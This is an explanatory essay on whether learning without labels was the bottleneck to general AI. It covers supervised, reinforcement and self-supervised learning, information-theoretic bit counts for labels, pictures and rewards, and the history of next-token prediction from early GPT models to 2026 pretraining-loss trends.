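# Unsupervised learning as a bottleneck to general AI, and whether model-based reinforcement learning would supply it

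## The three kinds of learning and the question about them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an automatic procedure nudges those numbers in whatever direction improves a score. Textbooks commonly distinguish supervised, reinforcement and unsupervised learning, which differ in where the score comes from.

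Unsupervised learning means learning from data that have neither human labels nor rewards. In the mid-2010s, many leading researchers regarded it as the main thing missing from AI. *Obstacles to progress in AI* (2016), a keynote from O'Reilly's AI conference in New York, listed breakthroughs in unsupervised or predictive learning among the requirements for significant progress, along with reasoning, attention and episodic memory. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quotes Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, as writing that everyone in deep learning "agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning". LeCun also admitted that the practical successes in image and speech recognition all used supervised learning. Researchers agreed much less about how machines would acquire the missing ability.

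### One robot, taught three ways

Imagine a robot with a camera and an arm, standing in a kitchen.

In supervised learning, a person goes through ten thousand of the robot's camera images and labels each one by typing a name such as "cup", "plate" or "kettle", which takes a lot of work. The network guesses a name for each image, and the training procedure compares the guess with the label. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the aim as generalisation, which means the robot should also respond correctly to a cup that was in none of the images.

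In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot learns from a reward instead of labels. The reward is a number set by an engineer's rule, such as 1 when the table is clean and 0 otherwise. The robot tries out movements, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Sutton and Barto identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the distinguishing features of RL. Clearing a table may take two hundred movements, and the robot cannot tell from a single 1 at the end which of them mattered. It must also choose between repeating the wiping motion that worked yesterday and risking a new one that might work better, a choice that does not arise in the pure forms of supervised and unsupervised learning.

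In unsupervised learning, the network predicts the next camera frame from the frames so far, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the real frame. No person has told the robot what a cup is or whether the table is clean, but a network that predicts these frames well has learned something about the kitchen, for example that a cup pushed over the edge of the table falls. A training target like this, which comes from the data itself, is called a prediction objective.

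The borders between the three kinds are partly a matter of convention. *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, defines unsupervised learning as any learning without human-annotated labels, which, read literally, would include the table-cleaning robot. Sutton and Barto argue that RL is different from unsupervised learning because an RL system tries to maximise reward, whereas an unsupervised one looks for hidden structure, and finding structure does not by itself solve the problem of getting reward. Christiano uses "reinforcement learning" for everything that optimises an objective set by external feedback, including supervised learning. One robot can learn in all three ways, and most large systems now combine them.

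### From "unsupervised" to "self-supervised"

Predicting the next frame is one way to learn from unlabelled data, but historically it was not the typical one. The tutorial site MLweb lists three older problems. Clustering sorts data into groups of similar items, so the robot might group images of round white things without having the word "plate". Density estimation learns how probable different data are, which lets a system generate new examples or detect unusual ones, such as an image of a kettle on the ceiling. Dimensionality reduction reduces each image to a short list of numbers that keeps most of what distinguishes it from the others.

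Self-supervised learning is narrower. LeCun and Ishan Misra, in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), define it as predicting any hidden part of the input from any part the system can observe. The hidden part can be a missing word in a sentence or a later frame of a video. Researchers have also devised more artificial puzzles, known as pretext tasks. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (Ozbulak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that restore the colours of a grey image, work out how far a photograph has been rotated, or put nine shuffled pieces of a picture back in place. The software makes each puzzle from the raw image, so it already has the answer.

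According to *Self-supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive* (2020), the term "self-supervised learning" first appeared in robotics, for systems that label their training data automatically by relating one sensor's signal to another's. For instance, a touch sensor in a robot's hand could mark the camera frames in which the hand met the table. LeCun did much to spread the term's wider use. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, traces the change through the titles of two LeCun keynotes, "Predictive Learning" in December 2016 and "Self-Supervised Learning" in February 2019. LeCun's explanation was that "unsupervised" is "both a loaded and confusing term". In computer vision, according to Ozbulak and colleagues, most papers before about 2020 describe their methods as unsupervised, and later papers describe similar methods as self-supervised. The argument for the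 new name was that these systems do receive supervision, but from the data. LeCun and Misra say that the systems use far more feedback signals than standard supervised or reinforcement learning.

Hernandez-Garcia thinks the renaming did not go far enough. On this account, "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" are mostly brand names, and the methods are all forms of supervised learning, since people design the puzzles and no system can learn without some built-in assumptions. This seems mathematically right, because the same procedure can train a network to predict a frame or to name a cup. But the two tasks differ in whether a person has to supply each answer, which is the difference that matters for the debate about general AI. Self-supervised learning is best understood as the main modern form of unsupervised learning, and most arguments about one carry over to the other.

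### Representations, policies and world models

As an image passes through a network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. This internal encoding, which later computation relies on, is called a representation. Ozbulak and colleagues quote an influential definition of representation learning by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, in which a good representation makes it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors. The standard way to test a representation is to train the network on a self-supervised task, keep only the part that encodes images, and then train one small new layer on top using labelled examples. If the robot's network can now tell cups from plates, its representation had already separated them, or nearly so. The long self-supervised stage at the start is called pretraining.

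In RL, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it perceives. The reward is the number it receives at each step, and the value of a situation is the total reward it can expect from there on. Holding a wet sponge gives the robot no reward, but it has a high value because it tends to lead to a clean table.

A world model is a learned predictor of how the environment changes, usually given the agent's actions. The robot might use one to predict where the cup will end up if its arm swings left. In model-based RL, the agent uses a world model, which it learns or its designers provide, to plan ahead or to practise without acting in the real kitchen. In model-free RL, the agent has no separate world model and learns good actions or values directly from trial and error.

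The phrase "world model" causes confusion because researchers use it in different senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that in model-based RL it covers both the state of the environment and the effect of actions on that state, and that the designers decide where in the system the model sits. Researchers who study the insides of networks often mean something weaker, an internal encoding of the state of the world in a network trained for another purpose. An example is a record of the board inside a network that predicts moves in the game Othello.

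The robot's frame predictor, which is trained by unsupervised learning, is already close to a world model in the RL sense. If it also receives the arm's next movement as an input, it becomes one, and the robot can use it to plan, as in model-based RL.

### Bits, entropy and cross-entropy

Several arguments about the three kinds of learning depend on how much information each kind provides, measured in bits. Shannon (1948) introduced this measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* and credited the word "bit" to the statistician J. W. Tukey. Learning that an event with probability *p* has happened provides −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer events provide more information. The result of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in eight provides 3.

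Suppose that every morning the robot finds a particular cup in one of four places. The probabilities below are the ones Shannon used for a four-letter alphabet.

| Where the cup is | How often | Surprise if the robot knows the true odds | Surprise if it thinks all four equally likely | Surprise if it expects the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Sink | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
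| Shelf | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Floor | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| **Average** | | **1.75 bits** | **2 bits** | **2.625 bits** |

Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the average surprise for an observer who knows the true odds. Here it is 1.75 bits, which is also the smallest average number of binary digits that can record the cup's position. The code 0 for table, 10 for sink, 110 for shelf and 111 for floor achieves this average.

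Cross-entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *q*, is the average surprise for an observer who relies on predicted probabilities *q* when the true probabilities are *p*. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* explains, it equals the entropy plus a penalty for the gap between *p* and *q*, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The penalty is 0.25 bits for a robot that treats the four places as equally likely and 0.875 bits for one that expects to find the cup on the floor, so a confident wrong belief is worse here than having no opinion. Training can remove the penalty but not the 1.75 bits of entropy, which come from the habits of whoever uses the cup.

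The same quantity is the usual score for language models. Their pretraining loss is the average cross-entropy of their predictions on text outside their training data, and lower is better. Programs often compute it with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 4 means that the average uncertainty of the predictions equals that of a choice among four equally likely options.

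In a set of slides, LeCun (2022) puts pure RL at a few bits for some samples, supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and self-supervised learning at millions of bits per sample. The magnitudes are similar in the kitchen example. A clean-or-not reward carries at most 1 bit, and a label from a list of a thousand objects at most about 10. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 7.4 million bits.

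That last figure is only an upper limit. A message reaches its maximum entropy only when every possibility is equally likely, and one frame of a kitchen looks very much like the one before it. Even ordinary English is roughly half redundant, by Shannon's estimate. Entropy also does not measure meaning, which Shannon set aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Flickering reflections on the kettle may contain many bits of information and still be of no use to a robot looking for the cup.

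### The question in two parts

There is no agreed definition of general AI. Some people mean a system that matches humans at nearly every intellectual task, while others mean one that could do most paid work. LeCun and Misra use a looser notion, which will serve as a working definition here. They describe a generalist system as one that can do many tasks and acquire new skills without massive amounts of labelled data. The kitchen robot would qualify if it could go on from wiping tables to cooking and mending the tap with little instruction. One drawback is that this definition already includes some independence from labels, which makes it easier to conclude that general AI needs unsupervised learning. A definition based on performance alone leaves open the possibility that enough labels or rewards would produce general AI.

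The first part of the question is whether learning without labels is the bottleneck to general AI. Calling unsupervised learning a bottleneck is a stronger claim than calling it useful or even necessary, because it implies that improvements elsewhere will achieve little until unsupervised learning improves. The 2016 keynote at the O'Reilly conference listed three requirements besides unsupervised learning, so a person could agree with it and still doubt that there was a single bottleneck.

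If the answer is yes, the second part of the question is how researchers would achieve powerful unsupervised learning. On the emergence view, it would arise from building better model-based RL agents. On the direct view, researchers must solve it before or apart from RL.

LeCun's abstract for his 2016 NeurIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, leans toward the direct view. It presents learning predictive models of the world as key to progress in AI and as a necessary component of model-based RL. Sutton and Barto come closer to the other view, though they do not predict that unsupervised learning would emerge from RL. They recommend starting from a complete, goal-seeking agent and studying only subproblems that have a clear role within it. The kitchen robot's engineers could keep improving how it plans to get the table clean and expect a good predictor of the kitchen to develop along the way,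 or they could first train the predictor on hours of video and only then give the robot a task.

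## Why learning without labels was called the bottleneck

### Who said it, and when

Hernandez-Garcia recounts that researchers soon realised how much the supervised successes of the early 2010s depended on huge labelled data sets. In a review for *Nature* at about that time, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) expected deep learning to have many more successes in the near future, because it needs little engineering by hand and can easily use more data and computing power. They expected unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals discover the structure of the world mostly by observing it.

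In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), an interview from that August, Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, called unsupervised learning one of the greatest open problems in machine learning. He said he could not even articulate what researchers wanted from it, and he knew of no important application in which it made a profound difference. His test for success was to let a system passively watch a lot of YouTube videos and then train it with labels to recognise objects. Unsupervised learning would have worked if the system became more accurate than it could have been without the videos, but Sutskever said "we haven't achieved it yet."

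LeCun's best-known statement came in March 2016, while AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. A post on the website Slashdot had claimed that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. According to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*, LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". If intelligence was a cake, he said, unsupervised learning would be the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. Researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake. LeCun added that this was only an obstacle people knew about, and asked about all the others.

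*Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (Synced, 2019) dates the cake analogy to LeCun's keynote in December 2016, but that March he had already referred to "previous statements". The keynote's abstract on the NeurIPS site says AI was missing common sense, which people and animals acquire by observing the world, acting in it and understanding its physical constraints. By October 2019, the slides for *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) labelled the cake self-supervised learning instead of unsupervised learning, and the icing and the cherry were unchanged.

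Christiano, on Arbital, thought it safe to say that many researchers expected the dominance of supervised and reinforcement learning to end. Even a dissenter, Mike Loukides, in O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, called the move to unsupervised learning "one of the truisms of modern AI". But they had no method for making that move. Christiano warned that nobody had much idea what future unsupervised learning would look like. His best guess was that it would resemble what already existed, namely good prediction and the ability to learn from a few labels combined with many unlabelled examples.

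Researchers gave four main arguments for the consensus. They are partly independent, and some are much better than others.

### Hinton's count of synapses and seconds

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, gave a version of the argument from brain size in a 2014 Reddit Q&A. LeCun quotes it in his slides *A Path to AI* and adds that Hinton had been saying the same thing since the late 1970s.

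The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or connections between nerve cells, and their strengths change as a person learns. Hinton rounded a lifetime to 10⁹ seconds, which is about 32 years. If experience has to set all those strengths, it must supply about 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁵ constraints per second, where a constraint is anything in the data that narrows down what the strengths should be. No child receives 100,000 labels or rewards per second. Hinton concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning, because only perception, including the sense of where one's own body is, supplies that many constraints. For a five-year-old, who has lived about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds and already talks and runs, the same calculation gives more than 600,000 constraints per second.

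Genes may determine much of the brain's wiring in advance, but the argument treats every synapse as a free quantity that experience must set. A foal can stand within hours of its birth, before it has had time to learn much. The human genome's three billion letters hold about 6 billion bits, too few to list every connection. The genome could still hold compact rules for wiring the brain, and if those rules tie many synapses together, experience has far fewer than 10¹⁴ quantities left to set, though nobody knows how many. In the same session, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*, Hinton said that we are probably a long way from understanding how the brain learns.

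The argument also assumes that a learner needs about one constraint for each parameter, or adjustable number. That is true of a straight line, which has two parameters and needs two points to fix them. Neural networks can learn with fewer constraints. *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Graves and Ranzato (2018), mentions that an image network with about 30 million parameters can memorise randomly assigned labels for all 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, a widely used labelled collection. The correct labels therefore cannot determine the network's parameters, because it has room to fit completely different labels as well. Yet networks of this kind, trained on the correct labels, recognise new photographs well. Hinton did not think spare parameters were fatal either, and suggested that the noise in nerve cells' signals helps the brain cope with having thousands of times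 more parameters than experiences.

LeCun's slides contain a weaker version of the argument that is less vulnerable to these objections. The more information a machine has to predict, the larger the machine that its training can support. On this view, labels are enough to train a useful image recogniser, but a learner on the scale of a brain would leave most of its capacity unused unless it also predicted something containing more information. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but the figure of 10⁵ per second is too uncertain to support much more than that.

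### Bits in labels and bits in pictures

The second argument is about the amount of information in the training data rather than the brain. LeCun based the proportions of the cake on his estimates of the bits per sample in each kind of learning.

Alex Graves, a researcher at DeepMind, worked out a concrete case in his half of the 2018 tutorial. Each ImageNet photograph has one of 1,000 labels. If all labels are equally likely, one label carries log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits, so the complete set carries

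1.28 million × 10 bits ≈ 12.8 million bits.

An uncompressed colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes up 128 × 128 × 3 × 8 = 393,216 bits. The complete set of pictures therefore takes up

1.28 million × 393,216 bits ≈ 500 billion bits,

or about 39,000 times as much as the labels.

Researchers could reuse a network trained on one task for another, but the skills never seemed to transfer as far or as fast as they wanted. Graves suggested this might be because labels and rewards don't contain enough information to teach transferable skills. A network can learn to name the objects in photographs without representing the laws of physics, but if it has to predict what it will observe, representing those laws can improve its predictions.

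One objection is that most raw bits are redundant or, like the flickering reflections on the kettle, useless. LeCun conceded the point on the slide with his estimates, writing "But these are unreliable bits!" under the millions of bits for unsupervised learning.

Graves showed how serious the problem is with the example of a network that generates pictures and is scored on how many bits it needs to encode real ones. Telling the network which of 1,000 objects a picture shows makes a huge difference to the pictures it generates, but improves the score by only about 10 bits per picture, in a file of almost 400,000 bits. Training on this score therefore rewards the network far more for getting textures right than for identifying the dog in a picture. Not everyone thought that a learner should try to model everything. Graves illustrated this doubt with a passage by the novelist Karl Ove Knausgaard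 about people who live under a constantly changing sky and never look at it, because the clouds contain no messages for them.

Even if only one bit in a thousand told the learner something lasting about objects and scenes, the ImageNet pictures would still supply 500 million useful bits, about 40 times as many as the labels. The advantage disappears only if the useful share is below about one in 39,000. That share depends on what the learner will later have to do, and neither LeCun nor Graves estimated it. Pictures therefore probably contain much more usable information than their labels do, but a given training method may not extract it.

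### How little a reward tells the learner

Rewards, like labels, need a human designer, as Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, point out, and they usually carry less information as well. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and learns only whether it succeeded, the average information per attempt is at most the entropy of the outcome:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

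This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 bits at 1% and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A robot that almost always fails to clean the table learns very little from failing again. The formula is symmetrical, so a robot that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, which makes its last few mistakes slow to remove.

A robot gets more information from seeing which of four places the cup is in each morning than from a label that only marks its guess right or wrong. Seeing the cup provides 1.75 bits on average, while the label provides 1 bit if the robot guesses "table" and 0.54 if it guesses "shelf". With only two possible places, the two kinds of feedback would be equally informative, because "wrong" would reveal the answer. The gap grows with the number of possible answers. For an untrained language model choosing among 100,000 equally likely tokens (words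 or pieces of words), seeing the correct one provides about 17 bits, while learning whether a random guess is right provides about 0.0002.

LeCun's 2019 slides list how much practice RL systems had needed. One needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level on Atari video games that people reach in 15 minutes. A Go program played 20 million games against itself, and a robot hand needed 10,000 years of simulated practice with a Rubik's cube. Simulations can run faster than real time on many machines at once, but a robot in a real kitchen cannot practise for 10,000 years, and it could break itself or the kitchen early on. A person who sits down at an Atari game has already spent years looking at moving objects, which makes these comparisons slightly unfair but also supports LeCun's point, because that earlier learning happened without a score.

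The argument returned in 2025. By then, AI companies were pretraining language models on text and then applying RL, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. Toby Ord compared the two stages in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits for most of the process, once the model predicts text fairly well. In RL, the model may produce more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long agentic tasks, before it receives a single bit. Ord estimated that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

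Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested a prediction from the same reasoning. If rewards carry so little information, a model should need few trainable parameters to store what it learns from them. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward. Training the smallest possible LoRA add-on for this model, which has 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. This is good evidence that RL added little information to the model, but it does not show that the information in the reward was the limit, because the task may have required only a small change.

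The table compares these figures with those for ImageNet. The numbers for labels, pictures and rewards are upper limits, and the one for text is Ord's rough estimate.

| Training signal | Number of items | Bits per item | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 1.28 million labels | about 10 | 12.8 million |
| ImageNet pictures at 128 × 128 | 1.28 million pictures | about 393,000 | 500 billion |
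| Rewards in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model | 5.3 million attempts | at most 1 | 5.3 million |
| Text in the pretraining of GPT-4 | about 10 trillion tokens | about 3 | 30 trillion |

One reply is that rewards need not be so sparse. An engineer can give the robot points for each plate it removes, or give a language model partial credit. Ord accepts that this raises the limit, and notes that a reward written as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Rewarding every step raises the limit further, in proportion to the number of steps, but somebody has to know which steps were good, and for a long piece of reasoning or a month-long project that can be as hard as labelling.

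Another reply, that small amounts of information add up over many attempts, is true, but they add up slowly. According to Thinking Machines Lab, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million attempts. These yielded at most 5.3 million bits, less than half the information in the ImageNet labels.

The most interesting reply is that the bits differ in value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and sometimes produces strong gains after ten, even though it should hardly work if judged by bits per token. The essay's explanation is that a reward bit is entirely about the task, whereas most pretraining bits concern things that do not affect success, such as which of two synonyms comes next. For learning the task,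 those bits are noise that can drown out the relevant ones.

In support, the essay compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides a signal on every token, so it ought to do much better if the number of bits were what mattered, but in practice it does worse. The essay describes itself as speculative and reports no new experiments, so this is a plausible hypothesis rather than a result. Ord had similarly conceded that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little value to anyone.

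*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that RL provides too few bits to teach a model language from scratch. RL works when the model already succeeds some of the time and needs only a small, precise change. The essay compares enlarging a network under the older kind of RL to enlarging a cave that a trickle of water is supposed to fill. The argument that reward carries too little information therefore seems right for a system that starts with no knowledge, but misleading for one that has already learned a great deal in some other way.

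### Learning by watching

The remaining argument, which the *Nature* review relied on, is the most intuitive. Animals and young children learn an enormous amount with hardly any labels. LeCun's examples in *A Path to AI* are depth, gravity and object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. His 2019 slides include a chart by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux that places these and similar achievements within about the first year of life. The argument is that a machine that learns as efficiently as children do will probably have to learn in a similar way. Sutskever went further in the interview with Beyer, saying that people never use any supervision. Even a child in a classroom does not receive long lists of questions paired with answers.

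Loukides disagreed with this description of childhood. The first steps in language may be unsupervised, but after the first "ma-ma-ma" a baby gets constant feedback, from praise for new words to preschool teachers who say "Use your words." Repeated games of peekaboo are a kind of training in object permanence. A toddler may need only half a dozen examples to tell cars from houses, but an adult with a picture book labels them, often without noticing. Lee Sedol and the chess champion Garry Kasparov needed years of lessons and coaching.

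This is a fair correction to Sutskever, but it weakens the argument less than it first appears to. Six labelled cars provide about six labels, far fewer than the thousands that an image network of the time needed. So few may be enough because the child has already built up a good representation from earlier looking. Peekaboo provides no labels. The adult shows the baby something informative, but the baby still has to learn from what it sees. Loukides conceded that unsupervised learning might be a prerequisite for general intelligence, but denied that it was the substance of it. He thought researchers should pay more attention to analogy, narrative and carrying ideas from one field into another.

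It is less clear that children learn by watching rather than by doing. LeCun was not consistent about this. *A Path to AI* describes most human and animal learning as unsupervised "through interaction with the world", while the 2019 slides say that babies learn largely by observation, "with remarkably little interaction". A baby who drops a spoon twenty times is choosing its own data, and might learn less from a video of someone else dropping one. This counts against the idea that a system could learn everything from passive recordings, but it doesn't affect the case against labels, because interaction does not require a reward.

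If evolution has already built in part of an infant's grasp of objects, the speed at which that grasp develops is weaker evidence of how infants learn. A machine without that inheritance might need far more observation, or its designers might need to build in some of the same structure.

There is also evidence that people do not always benefit from experience without feedback. The Max Planck Society's *Learning without feedback* summarises research in which learners reinforce their own guesses. This improves their performance when their existing mental representations suit the task, and can make it worse when they do not. Someone who confuses two kinds of bird, for example, may become more confident in the mistake with each sighting. Franziska Bröker, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that the usual view of unsupervised learning, in both cognitive science and machine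 learning, is "too optimistic". The research did not focus on AI, and sorting examples into categories without feedback differs from predicting the next frame, where each prediction can be checked against the frame that follows. Still, the research undermines the idea that people learn simply by being exposed to things.

Children show that some combination of inheritance, watching, acting and occasional teaching can produce general intelligence with few explicit labels. The comparison with children cannot show which of these contributes most. LeCun himself told IEEE Spectrum, in *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, that he disliked hearing people say that deep learning "works just like the brain".

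### A source of information without a method

If the arguments are sound, a system that starts with little built-in knowledge must get much of its learning signal from observation, because labels and rewards are too scarce to supply it. The bit counts support this better than the synapse count or the comparison with children. None of these arguments shows that unsupervised learning was the only bottleneck, and LeCun did not believe it was.

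They also leave open how to extract the signal. In 2015 Sutskever could not say what the goal of unsupervised learning was, and three years later Graves and Ranzato still described the basic challenge as the task being undefined. A designer has to pick one training task that will help with many others, without knowing which others. Predicting everything is the simplest choice, but most of the learning then goes into predicting pixels. Prediction is also difficult because, as LeCun noted in his 2016 abstract, the world is only partly predictable. When a cup could fall to the left or to the right, a network that must give a single answer tends to predict a blurred average of the two.

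The arguments also do not favour the direct view over the emergence view. A model-based RL agent that learns to predict its next observation also learns from observation, and receives the same millions of bits per frame as a network that only watches. Someone who expects unsupervised learning to arise from building such agents can accept LeCun's cake analogy and disagree only about which part to develop first.

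## How far text prediction removed the bottleneck

Predicting the next word of a text was the task that finally worked for language. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage.

### How a next-token predictor learns

A language model reads text as tokens. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. Suppose the training text reads "The robot left the wet cup on the rack to dry." If the model gave "dry" a probability of 60%, its loss on that token is −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.7 bits. If it gave "dry" only 5%, the loss is 4.3 bits. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the right token becomes a little more probable, and moves on. Over a text of *N* tokens, the average loss is

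*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. This is the cross-entropy from the kitchen example, with tokens in place of the cup's positions.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the total loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is also almost exactly the length of the file the model can compress the text into. The compression method, arithmetic coding, starts with a line from 0 to 1. The sender divides the line into slices, one for each possible first token, and makes each slice as wide as the model's probability for that token. The sender then takes the slice for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and so on. The final interval is as wide as the probability of the whole text, and the sender transmits one number inside it. A receiver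 with the same model can draw the same slices and use the number to recover the tokens. Better predictions leave a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to locate, so the file is shorter.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of ImageNet photographs. It reduced them to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for PNG, a standard image format. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the images and is far larger than they are. Still, it is surprising that a text predictor could find regularities in photographs at all.

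To predict text well, a model has to learn whatever the text depends on. Grammar helps with nearly every token, while facts help with fewer, such as the word after "The capital of Mongolia is". Skills such as arithmetic help too. To complete "347 + 285 =", a model could memorise the sums in its training text, but most of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers never appear there, and a model that has learned to add can get those right too. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer, where predicting the name well requires following the plot.

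The prediction objective does not guarantee that a model will learn these skills. A model that is too small, or has seen too little text, will make only shallow guesses, and the tokens that depend on real understanding are rare enough that getting them wrong barely changes the average loss. Researchers had to find out by experiment whether prediction would lead to skills in practice.

### From one sentiment unit to GPT-3

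An early sign came in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Nobody had labelled the reviews for the network, but tracking sentiment helps with prediction because happy and angry customers use different words.

The first GPT followed in 2018, in the paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which OpenAI announced as "Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning". The researchers, Sutskever among them, pretrained a network on about 7,000 unpublished books and then trained it further on labelled examples of tasks such as answering questions. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. When they trained the same network on the labels alone, its average score fell from 74.7 to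 59.9. Sutskever had described almost the same test in 2015, with YouTube videos instead of books, and unsupervised learning had now passed it.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which attempted tasks without any labelled training. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and could learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to those parameters. After seeing a few sums, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

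None of these systems was an agent. They had no reward, took no actions and did not plan. OpenAI was also working on RL at the time, and in 2019 its program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, but it could only play Dota 2. RL became important for language models later, when companies used it to train pretrained models to follow instructions and reason at length. The direct view's prediction was therefore correct for text. This does not rule out the emergence view, because OpenAI Five was model-free and nobody had put comparable effort into model-based agents that learn language.

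### OpenAI's record of its losses

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their best models, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a November post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives them for models from GPT-3.5 onward. The losses were measured on one collection of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results.

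The post calls these figures log-perplexities but does not give the base of the logarithm. The table below converts them, assuming they are in nats, as is usual in machine learning. It includes a Microsoft model; Mustafa Suleyman, the company's AI chief, reported its loss on the same code.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Compressed size of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1,428 bits |
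| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1,313 bits |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 1,182 bits |
| The model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1,096 bits |

From GPT-4 to the mathematics model, perplexity fell from 2.48 to 2.14, or from about two and a half equally likely choices per token to slightly more than two. The improvement per token is small, but it adds up over a passage. Over 1,000 tokens the difference is 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 nats, or 216 bits, so the later model gives the same passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher. If OpenAI's figures are in bits rather than nats, the perplexities are 1.88 and 1.69, the difference is 150 bits, and the factor is about 10⁴⁵.

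Those factors are enormous mostly because the passage is long. The saving of 216 bits is more informative because it could be concentrated in a few tokens. A model would save as much by raising the probability it gives the correct token from one in a thousand to nearly one, on 22 of the 1,000 tokens. In a program, those could be the tokens that depend on understanding what the code is for.

Some of the remaining loss is entropy that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. If this entropy is 0.6 nats, the removable loss has roughly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16 nats. If it is 0.3 nats, the removable loss has fallen by only a quarter. Pachocki expects that progress in reducing the loss will appear to slow as it nears this limit, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence.

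### Why the loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, plotted by release date. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, compared with just under one at the later rate.

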